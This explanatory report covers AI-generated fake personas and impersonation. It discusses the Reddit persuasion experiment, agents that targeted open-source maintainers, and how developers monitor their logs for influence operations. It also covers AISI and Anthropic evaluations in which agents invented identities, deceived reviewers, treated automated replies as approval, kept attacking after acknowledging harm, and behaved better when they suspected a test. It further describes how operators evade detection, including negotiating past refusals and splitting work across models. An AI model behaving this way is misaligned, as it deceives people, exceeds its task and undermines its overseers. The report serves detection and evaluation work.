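Software can help a little. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested automated judges on 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's conversations. The commercial detector GPTZero picked the human in 89% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 78%, compared with 55% for the original interrogators. Personas fooled Opus 4.6 as well, cutting its accuracy from 96% to 59%, but made little difference to GPTZero.

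These judges knew that exactly one conversation in each pair involved an AI. Someone checking a single conversation has no such guarantee, and GPTZero was 77% accurate on single conversations. The best judges were also newer than the AI partners and may have learned from similar text. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones says that people dealing with strangers online "should be much less confident that they know they're talking to a human".

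### The undisclosed accounts on Reddit

Jones and Bergen's interrogators knew that one of their partners was an AI, but users of the Reddit forum r/changemyview were not told that AI accounts were posting there. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that University of Zurich researchers used these accounts to post 1,783 comments over about four months. Users of the forum post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind, and the researchers counted deltas to measure how persuasive the comments were.

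Some of the accounts had invented personas, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers said in their preliminary write-up that no user had raised concerns that AI was writing the comments. This is weaker evidence than a test in which people have to give an answer, because a reader who suspects a bot may not say so. Reddit's automatic spam filters did eventually hide 21 of the 34 accounts from other users, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. The filters may have been responding to how the accounts behaved, not to signs of AI in their writing.

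The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen and rejected the idea that deceiving a community without its consent was low-risk.

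According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university's ethics committee had warned the researchers that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not legally binding. Reddit banned the accounts, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion acceptably by using an offline archive of the forum. But an archive cannot show whether people notice an AI account in a live discussion. Gressel and colleagues studied this in a more defensible way. Their volunteers agreed to join a study of online relationships, an ethics board approved the deception, and the researchers told everyone the truth at the end. However, these volunteers had agreed to talk to a stranger every day, so they are not quite like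 people whom a stranger contacts unexpectedly.

### When the account claims to be a particular person

An impersonator copies someone who exists, so a platform can look for the original. In *The Doppelgänger Bot Attack*, Goga, Venkatadri and Gummadi (2015) did this on Twitter by searching for accounts with similar names, then comparing their photographs, biographies and locations. Many people share a name, but two accounts with the same name and photograph usually portray the same person.

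Two accounts in the same person's name may both belong to that person, perhaps one for work and one for friends. Creation dates help identify a copy, which is normally newer than the original. Contacts also help, since accounts with the same owner often had some in common, while impersonators shared very few with their victims.

The researchers identified impersonators by watching for Twitter to suspend one account in a pair of lookalike accounts. They gathered 16,572 cases this way, though the method misses any copy that Twitter didn't suspend. Most victims were ordinary people, not celebrities. Operators had cloned their profiles to make realistic accounts for purposes such as selling followers. Paid workers who judged accounts for the study caught about twice as many impersonators when they could see the original alongside the copy. Someone who receives an unexpected friend request from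 a colleague can make the same comparison by searching for the colleague's name.

Shared contacts can also mislead. An impersonator who wants to defraud a victim's friends will try to befriend them first, and each friend who accepts makes the fake account more convincing to the next. An AI agent can reword the victim's biography or generate a new picture of her face, so a search for exact copies may find nothing. But the account must still resemble her enough for her friends to recognise her, so a platform can compare names and faces even when the text and image files differ.

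Matching fails if the person being impersonated has no profile on the same service. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that someone had used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, through the encrypted messaging app Signal, and left voicemails for at least two of them. The account's display name was "Marco.Rubio@state.gov", which looks like an official email address, but Signal users can choose any display name. The recipients could learn far more by calling Rubio's office on a number they already had. AI supplied the voice and writing style, but a person may well have run the account.

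### The author name on a code change

Software projects have a similar weakness. Most record changes with a program called Git, which takes the author's name and email address from settings on the author's own computer. Git does not check them, so a change can carry the name of a trusted maintainer who has never seen it. GitHub separately records which account uploaded the change, and that account may belong to someone other than the named author.

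A digital signature is much better evidence. The author signs the change with a private key, and GitHub marks it as verified if the signature matches a public key on the author's account. Altering the change afterwards invalidates the signature. Setup takes a few minutes, but many honest programmers never do it, so a missing signature is a reason to ask questions only in a project that requires one.

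A valid signature shows that someone with access to the key signed the change, but not that the account's stated identity is true. Jia Tan could sign his own work, and an agent can sign if its owner or a thief gives it the key.

### Three agents that approached open-source projects

In February 2026 Nolan Lawson, who maintains the PouchDB database, received an email from Kai Gritun, the account that had opened 103 pull requests in two weeks. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) quotes the message, in which the sender called itself "an autonomous AI agent" and cited at least six accepted pull requests on OpenClaw. The account's GitHub profile had no such notice, so maintainers who had seen only the profile may have thought they were helping a human newcomer.

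Lawson works for Socket, a security company that called the practice "reputation farming" and warned that it could prepare the way for supply-chain attacks. Gritun's email disclosed that an AI agent had sent it, but accepted changes show only that earlier code was good enough. An operator with worse intentions could build the same record without the disclosure.

MJ Rathbun's dispute with Matplotlib began over a small speed improvement. Willison notes that the project had labelled the task "Good first issue", which marks work suited to newcomers. Shambaugh refused the change under a policy requiring human contributors, according to Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*. In a reply quoted by 404 Media, the agent left out the policy and accused him personally of deciding that "AI agents aren't welcome contributors".

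Shambaugh could enforce the policy without knowing who ran the account, but he needed to know that to hold someone responsible for the attack. The operator later came forward anonymously. According to a follow-up post by Shambaugh, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, the operator said the agent was a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. He had given it its own accounts and switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. He left it running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

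In May 2026, a developer of Fedora, a version of Linux, noticed that an established contributor's account had assigned itself dozens of bug reports that its owner had no power to fix. It had closed other reports with AI-generated comments, some of which just repeated the original report. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere*, a report by LWN.net, adds that the agent sent pull requests to several other projects, which accepted some of them.

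The agent also submitted an incorrect fix to Anaconda, Fedora's installer. A maintainer objected, but the agent kept producing justifications until he gave in. It's FOSS reports that the Anaconda team later reversed the change, but two related changes had already been released in version 45.5.

The developer who noticed the activity assumed the account's owner was running an agent himself, and wrote to advise him to give it less freedom. It's FOSS discusses the case as an example of what can happen when someone's account is compromised. A project needs to know which explanation is right, because it can reason with a careless owner but has to lock a thief out. Fedora revoked the account's group privileges, a sensible first step in either case. Checking the account's age, name or record would not have revealed a problem, because all three were genuine.

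### What to do before agreeing to a request

**You can check someone's identity through a contact method you already know.** If someone messages you claiming to be a colleague, you can call the number you had for her before the message arrived. An incoming call is no substitute, because the caller may be using a cloned voice, and a phone number in the message may connect you to the impostor. The check takes a few minutes and is occasionally embarrassing. It fails if an attacker also controls the contact method you use to check, such as a hacked email account.

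In the Fedora case, a phone call to the contributor could have established whether he knew what his account was doing, though he might have lied or defended the agent's work.

An invented persona has no contact details already known to be genuine. The person approached can instead look up the claimed employer's number independently, or ask to speak to someone they both know. These checks are a lot to ask of a volunteer who has offered to fix a typo, and a freelancer may have no employer to call. A personhood credential would show that a real person had vouched for the account, but not that the name on the account was that person's own.

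Searching for the stranger's name is quicker but proves less, since an operator can publish a persona's history too. Even a respectable outlet can publish errors. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the Matplotlib maintainer Shambaugh writes that Ars Technica's article about the attack on him included a quotation he had never written. *AI Agents Are Destroying Open Source* (2026) says that an AI tool had fabricated the quotes and that Ars Technica retracted the article.

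**Praise from new accounts should not count as independent.** Two seemingly unrelated accounts that praise the same pull request may belong to the same operator, as in the AISI incident. This rule mainly hurts honest newcomers, whose opinions count for nothing until they have a record. It fails if an operator persuades a real, trusted person to vouch for the fake persona.

**The recipient can judge the request or the code on its merits.** A maintainer, for example, can ask whether she would accept a change if her worst enemy had sent it. To answer, she has to read the code and perhaps run it in isolation, which can take hours for a change that an agent wrote in minutes. Reading may not be enough, since the XZ Utils backdoor depended partly on altered release files, which someone reading only the project's ordinary source code would not have seen.

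Requests for money are harder to test. If an online friend recommends an investment site, being able to deposit a small sum and withdraw it doesn't show that the site is legitimate. Gressel and colleagues found that scammers plan for this test. They show victims early gains and often let them make real withdrawals, then press for larger sums. When the victim tries to withdraw those, the scammers invent a fee or freeze the account. A better test is to check with a financial regulator whether the firm has permission to operate, using the regulator's own website and not a link from the friend.

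An agent can answer every objection within seconds, at any hour, and never gets tired. The Anaconda maintainer gave in after a series of replies, although the fix was still wrong. A maintainer under pressure can slow the exchange down by limiting the number of rounds, after which the request waits for a second reviewer who has not taken part. The maintainer can also refuse to let the threat of bad publicity influence the decision, though Shambaugh's experience suggests this can be unpleasant.

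Delaying an honest request can harm users, since a security fix may be urgent and they remain exposed until it is applied. Delay also does little against an operator who, like Jia Tan, is prepared to spend years earning trust. It helps most at the end of such a campaign, when the operator needs something and has a reason to hurry.

None of these steps requires deciding whether the sender is an AI, which is an advantage because people are bad at telling. The same checks also work against human impostors.

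### Limits on who can contribute

A maintainer who receives hundreds of pull requests cannot investigate each sender, so some projects have changed the rules for everyone. Some of the new rules restrict AI, some restrict strangers, and some restrict both.

Fedora's policy, adopted in 2025, allows AI assistance but makes human contributors fully accountable and requires them to be open about the tools they use. This gives the project grounds to act against an owner who lets an agent run unsupervised, but it does not stop an agent whose owner ignores the policy, as the Anaconda case showed. In *Our AI policy vs code of conduct and vs reality*, a discussion at the compiler project LLVM, one participant supported disclosure when a tool has generated most of a contribution, but thought it excessive to require it for every use, which would include even a search engine's automatic summary. A narrower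 rule is easier for honest people to follow, but they have to judge for themselves when they have used enough help to disclose it.

GitHub has long let projects temporarily limit who can comment or open pull requests. For up to six months, a project can block accounts less than a day old or admit only people who have contributed before. *AI Agents Are Destroying Open Source* reports that on 13 February 2026 GitHub began letting projects turn pull requests off altogether. Turning them off stops unwanted pull requests from both agents and people, but the project loses the feature that made GitHub popular.

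Vouching is less drastic. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool called Vouch in early 2026. A project that uses it can require a trusted member to vouch for newcomers before they contribute, and can publicly denounce people it wants to keep out. Projects can use one another's lists, so trusted contributors don't have to start again at each one. But this can also spread mistakes. If one project had vouched for Kai Gritun because of several good changes, others might have admitted the account without checking anything themselves.

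The main objection to all these limits is that they shut out honest newcomers. In the earlier example of a project with 200 honest new contributors and one attacker, closing pull requests to strangers would turn away all 201. A student with no contacts in the field may have no one to vouch for her, and she would normally make those contacts by getting contributions accepted. Projects also lose future maintainers this way, which matters when a project depends on a single tired volunteer, as XZ Utils did.

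Some maintainers accept that drawback because reviewing poor submissions leaves them less time to help anyone. The LLVM participant favoured stricter treatment of new contributors, arguing that established ones can better judge what is worth submitting. That is probably true on average, but a limit on newcomers would not have applied to the Fedora account, which was already established, and Jia Tan would eventually have earned a voucher.

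A project can reduce the harm to newcomers by limiting what they can do instead of excluding them. For example, it could accept one small pull request from each new account and not review another until it has settled the first. An honest student loses little, because she is unlikely to have ten changes ready at once. An agent with one account could no longer flood the project, although an operator with 50 accounts could still open 50 pull requests. The limit also keeps the work small enough for a maintainer to read the code properly. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), OpenClaw's maintainers discuss a surge of pull requests that made them rethink how they review code and decide which contributors to trust.

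## Watching for fake personas in an AI developer's own logs

When an operator uses a commercial model, the developer's logs usually contain the full transcript, including any tool calls, which are commands the model issues to do things such as open a web page or send an email. A social media company usually notices an influence operation after its posts start circulating. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) points out that a developer may see the operation earlier, while the operator is still choosing targets and writing material. Once the posts are out, the developer has to rely on public information and other companies to learn what happened to them.

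### What the logs contain

The clearest sign is an instruction to write as several people. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes operators who prompted ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese and posed as Americans from various backgrounds. Readers of the posts could not see the language of the prompts. Connecticut Public (2025) reported that another Chinese operation, "Sneer Review", used ChatGPT to write both posts and the comments replying to them. On TikTok or X, this might have looked like a conversation between strangers, but OpenAI could see that one operation had written both sides.

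Some operators also ask for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). If operators run the code themselves, the developer sees the code but not the accounts it controls. If an AI agent registers the accounts through tool calls, the log should show each attempt and the name the agent entered.

Operators' internal work reports can reveal more than their posts do. The operators in the June report had ChatGPT polish work reports that described their security precautions. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation in Latin America. The operation used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases OpenAI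 did not see the operators using its models to write campaign material, so searching only for fake posts would have missed much of the evidence.

The reports described a research centre that the operators seem to have controlled through an invented persona, "Mia Clark". According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the centre recruited people in Latin America who apparently did their research in good faith. An identity check on those employees would have found nothing wrong.

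### The 2025 "influence-as-a-service" case

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operator who ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Each account had a persona with its own political leanings. Claude wrote the personas' replies and decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore other people's posts. Anthropic could see when Claude decided that a persona should ignore a post, whereas a platform cannot easily tell that decision from a failure to notice the post.

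Anthropic's investigators used classifiers and two methods for analysing large numbers of conversations. Clio groups similar conversations. In hierarchical summarisation, a model summarises individual conversations and then summarises the summaries.

The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. This does not mean the operation failed, because the operator was aiming for sustained contact. The amount of engagement is also not evidence that anyone changed their mind.

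### From a flagged conversation to a ban

Developers typically run automated classifiers and group related activity for people to investigate, then ban the accounts and notify other companies. An investigation can also begin with a tip. The table shows how Anthropic found five of the operations in its 2026 report. The last column uses the Breakout Scale, which runs from One (a single community on a single platform) to Six.

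| Operation | False identities | How Anthropic found it | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake local newsrooms, traced to a French advertising agency | About 70 news sites with invented reporters, 70 matching X accounts and over 250 commenting accounts | Continuing investigations in the region | Two |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 X accounts | Internal detection | Two |
| Network aligned with an Iranian opposition group | A real activist's copied Telegram account; AI-generated "ordinary Iranians" | Internal investigation | Two |
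| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 influencer accounts; a copy of a Swiss organisation | Internal investigation | Three |
| Pro-government posts in Kenya | Accounts posting from batches of 50 tweets | Tip from OpenAI | One |

Classifiers can fail because each conversation looks harmless. Gressel and colleagues had this problem when they ran safety filters on romance-baiting dialogues. It also arose when a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 personas on over 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, the personas talked to at least 25,000 people and the system handled about 2.36 million messages. The studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion chatbot, and Anthropic says the deception was not visible within any single exchange. The evidence was in the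 operation as a whole, which sold paid messages to people who believed they were meeting humans.

The studio also hired real people, about one for every three AI personas, to take live video calls and follow users on social media. So a user who asked for a call to check that a match was human might have spoken to a real person.

A refusal doesn't stop a determined operator. When Claude refused parts of the Malaysian work, the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building. A developer that looked only at the last, harmless-sounding request would miss the earlier ones that showed its purpose.

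Grouping conversations by the person behind them is difficult because an account does not always correspond to one person. A man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. In an unrelated biology case, one account belonged to a reseller passing on requests from more than a dozen customers. Grouping by account would separate the man's conversations and combine those of the reseller's customers.

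Similar prompts can help link accounts run by the same operator. The man in Bangladesh used a program that always requested 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts. But people can also copy each other's methods, so customers who use the same template may never have met. One influence operator was building a course to teach his workflow to others.

Human investigators can trace material from the logs to outside websites. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how AI-written social media posts led investigators to the website of a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site attributed to experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One author page used the name and photograph of a real Australian food scientist and presented her as an expert on migration. OpenAI's models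 had not written the site's articles, so investigators could not have found the copying from ChatGPT logs alone.

Accounts that post the same images may still be unrelated. In a case it called "Tech and Tariffs", OpenAI noticed that one X account had posted the same images as accounts from an earlier Chinese operation, but judged that this did not prove a connection.

Bans are often temporary. After Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave researchers covert access to its models, the operator returned within days. Anthropic can now require identity checks when it suspects resale or use from an unsupported country, but a reseller may find someone willing to pass the check. The personas' accounts also stay online after a ban until social media companies remove them.

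### When nobody asked for the persona

The operators in these cases wanted to deceive people, but in the AISI incident, Mythos 5 invented Lena Brandt without being told to deceive anyone. Searching the customer's prompts for instructions to pose as someone would therefore have found nothing.

Some signals appear whether the customer intends the deception or the agent starts it on its own, because they come from what the agent does. It may register several accounts under different names, keep notes on its personas or write both sides of a discussion. Signals about the customer help only in the first case, because an honest customer whose agent starts inventing people has no reason to hide their location, rotate accounts or write reports for a propaganda office.

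A developer could look for fake personas by comparing an agent's actions with its task. An agent assigned to attack a simulated network has no need to pose as a German engineer on GitHub. The comparison is harder when the task is vague, such as "get this change accepted", because the agent might treat inventing a supporter as a way to do it.

If the model acted without being asked, the developer would need to stop the agent, warn the customer and correct the model's behaviour, because banning the customer would not fix the cause. But the developer may not be able to tell from the logs whose idea it was. An operator could have given the instruction in another session or through another company's model, and a dishonest operator could blame the agent.

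### Activity outside the developer's view

If an operator runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computers, the developer has no logs to search or account to ban. A company that hosts such models for customers could monitor their use, but an operator with their own hardware doesn't need a host.

Anthropic met this limit in a surveillance case. A consultant used Claude to design a phone-interception platform for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on a model hosted on the service's own premises. Banning the consultant stopped his work with Claude but did not affect the platform. Someone could build a persona operation in the same way, using a commercial model to write the software and a local one to talk to victims. The commercial model's developer would then see the coding work but not the conversations with victims.

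Operators also split work between AI companies. The dating-app studio used Claude for its personas, another model to suggest replies for the paid workers and a third to edit profile pictures. A company that saw only the pictures would have had little reason to suspect fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun said he spread its work across several companies.

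Even a customer who uses only one developer's models may leave no readable record, because some services promise not to keep the content of conversations (zero data retention). This protects hospitals and law firms, for example, but Anthropic found that the covert research platform had used such a service to hide its users' requests.

### Innocent personas and private conversations

A novelist may ask for five characters who argue about an election. A security company may need emails from an invented colleague to test whether a client's staff will reveal their passwords. Researchers also invent people, and the prompts Orlando and colleagues used in their simulated network would look like a propaganda campaign to anyone who didn't know all the readers were simulated.

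How the text is used is better evidence of deception than a request for personas, since a novelist may request personas too but has no need to post each character's lines from a different X account. Security testers do send deceptive messages to real people, so the developer may have to ask whether the client agreed to the test. Checking takes staff time and delays honest work, and a criminal can forge a letter of permission.

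Anthropic banned a surveillance company's account after finding more than 255 synthetic social media identities, although it had no evidence that anyone had used them in an operation. Banning an account this early may prevent harm, but it also means acting before the customer has deceived anyone with the personas.

Investigators who search logs for fake personas may also read the private messages of victims, who never agreed to Anthropic's terms. Some users of the dating apps told the personas about serious illness or acute distress. In the Iranian opposition case, the operators had Claude read about 8,400 of an activist's posts to imitate him, then used the copied account to talk to his contacts. They also analysed almost 52,000 archived messages to build profiles of people in Iran.

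Developers can reduce this intrusion by having software summarise and group conversations, then letting staff open only those that give a specific reason for concern. Developers still have to keep the conversations for a while, and a summary may leave out the detail that would have exposed the deception.

### Sharing evidence with platforms

Developers already share website addresses, social media handles and descriptions of operators' methods. For the fake newsrooms, Anthropic published sample sites with their paired X accounts and an identifier that linked all the sites to one account. It gave Apple and Google other details about the dating apps directly, including how the apps behaved differently during store review. Publishing everything would also have shown the operators what to change.

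Companies can learn from each other's cases. A tip from OpenAI about a Kenyan operator who had returned to OpenAI's service led Anthropic to related activity on Claude. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), OpenAI used Anthropic's published work to link an operation to "A2Z", one of its earlier cases.

They could also compare the posts. A developer could turn each suspicious post into a hash, a short code that is the same whenever the text is the same, and a platform could search for matching posts without receiving the rest of the conversation. But changing one character changes an ordinary hash completely. When Anthropic investigated Russian state media, it found that a Sputnik Africa post matched Claude's text exactly, while RIA Novosti headlines varied slightly from it. Ordinary hashes would have matched only the Sputnik Africa post. Methods that tolerate edits would find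 more matches but also produce more false ones, especially for short posts.

Platforms could also send information to developers. A platform that has removed 40 connected accounts could send their longest posts to several developers, and each could check whether one customer had generated them. This would help a developer find an operation whose individual prompts look innocent, provided the developer still had the logs.

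The AI developer and the platform hosting the fake accounts often have no identifier in common. The developer knows a customer's payment details and prompts, while the platform knows the devices and phone numbers behind its accounts. VPNs and resellers can hide any overlap. Sharing more personal data would make matching easier, but it would also expose the data of more honest users, and one company's mistaken suspicion could get someone banned from several services. Competing companies may also hesitate to reveal how their detectors work.

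### What the published cases leave out

Threat reports cover only operations that a developer caught and chose to publish. Anthropic says it selected its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. For a separate study of cyberattacks, Anthropic analysed only the 832 banned accounts it had enough detail about. Careless operators may be overrepresented in such samples because they leave more to analyse. The reports therefore cannot show what share of persona operations developers catch.

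It is also unclear how much these operations achieve. Most of the influence content that Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement, partly because the company stopped some operations early. Others lasted longer. Antoniuk reports that an Iranian operation used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles, including republished ones, in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The first article appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026, the month OpenAI announced the bans.

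## Testing AI models for fake identities and monitoring them during tests

An evaluator can give a model hundreds of similar tasks and count how often it invents people without being told to. Threat reports cannot provide this rate. AISI ran such tests after its July 2026 incident. In October it published results for eight models, along with an experiment that replayed part of the original Mythos 5 run.

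### AISI's 100 scenarios

Each scenario in the study by Järviniemi and colleagues is a cybersecurity exercise with a named target. Agents on long tasks periodically condense their history into notes and continue from those, so each scenario opens with a summary of earlier failed attempts. Another model, Claude Opus 5, makes up the result of every command the agent runs, which means the agent never reaches a real network or person. AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

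AISI recorded how far each run went. In the first two stages, which affect nobody, the agent investigates an outside software project and develops an attack on it. In the later stages, it creates a fake identity, tries to influence a human reviewer and delivers malicious code to the project. The table gives the share of runs that reached the delivery stage.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Delivered malicious code |
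|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

The rates at which models delivered malicious code understate how often they created fake identities. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 54 of its 200 runs (27%), more than three times as often as it delivered malicious code. It ran out of context, the amount of text a model can handle at once, in 153 of the 200 runs, so it might have gone further with more context. An agent normally needs an account before it can submit code, so the other models' delivery rates are probably a rough minimum for how often they created fake identities.

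The lowest figures rest on very few events. The 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 represents a single run. Opus 5.5 made no deliveries in 300 runs, but its true rate in these scenarios could still be about 1%, or somewhat higher because AISI ran each scenario three times instead of writing 300 different ones.

Models also stopped for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would run into practical obstacles. GPT-5.5's 0% rate could therefore rise if those obstacles were removed. Many of the obstacles were registration checks. In one run that stalled, Mythos 5 wrote that the "GitHub account path" was "captcha-dead".

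*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), an earlier AISI report that used the same method, reports that runs often ended at this stage when the agent repeatedly failed CAPTCHAs or could not get a disposable email address. But these CAPTCHAs were simulated, and GPT-6 Astra correctly found a bug in one of them. The rate at which models created fake identities therefore depends partly on how well Opus 5 imitated a sign-up page.

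Like Jia Tan, GPT-6 Astra sometimes used its identities to send harmless contributions before the malicious one. It also posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, as the agent in the July incident did. In one run, it reasoned that its account now had a bad reputation and considered starting again with a new identity.

Souly and colleagues made the instructions clearer by adding one sentence, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope," to the ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most in early testing. This reduced deliveries from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

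The same ten scenarios showed that an unattended agent can treat an automatic reply as permission. GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a particular action in 82% of runs and always received the same automatic reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it took this as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. An evaluator could avoid this by having the automatic reply state that nobody has approved anything.

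None of these rates estimates how often agents invent people in ordinary work. AISI's pipeline generated scenarios likely to provoke an attack, and all of them were hacking exercises.

### Replaying the July run

In the July incident, the agent had described the developers it targeted as characters in the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether better information would have stopped it. They took the agent's notes from just before it submitted the malicious code, replaced misleading words such as "personas", and added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the task had never named him, and that the attack would affect real people. For each number of clarifications they tried, they let the model continue 25 times, for up to 50 turns each, with simulated results. They also asked the model about the maintainer separately.

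After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it kept attacking. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every run. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which also told the model to undo what it had already done to the developers. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The experiment is a hard test because the notes still described an attack in progress and listed the next steps. It shows more about how difficult it is to stop an agent that has already committed to a deception than about what makes an agent start one. The explicit prohibition also worked in 22 of 25 runs, which the clarifications alone never did.

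Other models behaved similarly, though less consistently. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, all except Opus 5.5, often continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Models that stopped usually left their earlier posts in place, so an evaluator who interrupts a run still has to find the accounts, remove their posts and warn the people they contacted.

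Anthropic got a more encouraging result in its September 2026 assessment of four other incidents, in which Claude models reached the real internet during hacking exercises. In one, Mythos 5 registered an account with PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and published a malicious package there. Anthropic replayed that run with an added line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. In these replays, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do so.

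Where the information appears may explain some of the difference. Anthropic put its line in the most recent output, while AISI's clarifications were spread through long notes. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since reading it. A warning at the start of a 34-hour run may therefore have little effect by the time the agent is registering accounts.

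### Why a low rate can mislead

A model that recognises a test of its conduct may behave better than it otherwise would. This is evaluation awareness, and it makes the measured rate too low:

measured rate = *a* × (rate when the model suspects a test) + (1 − *a*) × (rate when it does not)

Here *a* is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test. Suppose a model creates fake identities in 10% of the runs in which it doesn't suspect a test, and in none of the others. If *a* is 90%, the evaluator will see fake identities in 1% of all runs.

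Mythos 5 mentioned in its chain of thought that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs. Newer Anthropic models attacked much less but mentioned this far more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement is real. Counting suspicions in the chain of thought is also an imperfect measure of test awareness. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 identified it as at least partly an alignment test 45% of the time. It may have suspected this earlier without writing it down, or the question may have prompted the idea.

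An evaluator could look only at runs in which the model never mentioned that it might be in a test. That comparison is also flawed, because a model may raise that possibility specifically when it is considering something it should not do. The remaining runs would then be those with the least temptation to misbehave.

Believing that the world is simulated can also make a model more willing to deceive, since it may think that deceiving simulated people harms nobody. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. The results were in fact fabricated, so GPT-6 Astra's 32% delivery rate may be higher than it would be on a real network.

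But a model's belief that nothing is real is a poor excuse for bad behaviour. Souly and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets it had earlier called probably real. It also invented evidence, such as by claiming that a 64-character code had only 63 characters and was therefore fake. Models sometimes mistake real work for a simulation too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that 0.76% of its internal traffic contained signs that a model thought it was in a simulation. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says nothing is real. The July incident supports this advice because the developers were real.

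### Where Anthropic's results differ

Anthropic built its own simulated exercises, and its results look much worse for the newer models.

| Model | AISI: delivered malicious code | Anthropic: took a severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Much of the gap could come from what each organisation counted. Anthropic's category includes faking an identity, deceiving a person, planting a malicious file and breaking into someone else's system, so a run could count long before any code was delivered. Anthropic also used an automated auditor that tried to draw out bad behaviour, and warns that this probably raised the rates. AISI's 0.3% offers little reassurance that Mythos 5.1 doesn't invent people. Anthropic's 33% can't be used to measure how often it does, because the figure combines fake identities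 with other actions.

In every harmful run, Mythos 5 had expressed a belief that something was fake. It treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of these runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people as bots or actors.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models did better, with Anthropic crediting training and AISI pointing to evaluation awareness. Anthropic has some direct evidence for its view. It took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it more exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

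Anthropic had removed early versions of these exercises from Mythos 5's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. It now calls the removal a mistake. The comparison is good evidence that training can reduce biased reasoning, but Anthropic measured that reasoning in simulations, where the model's awareness of being tested could also affect the scores. Both explanations could be true, and neither organisation has shown how much each contributes.

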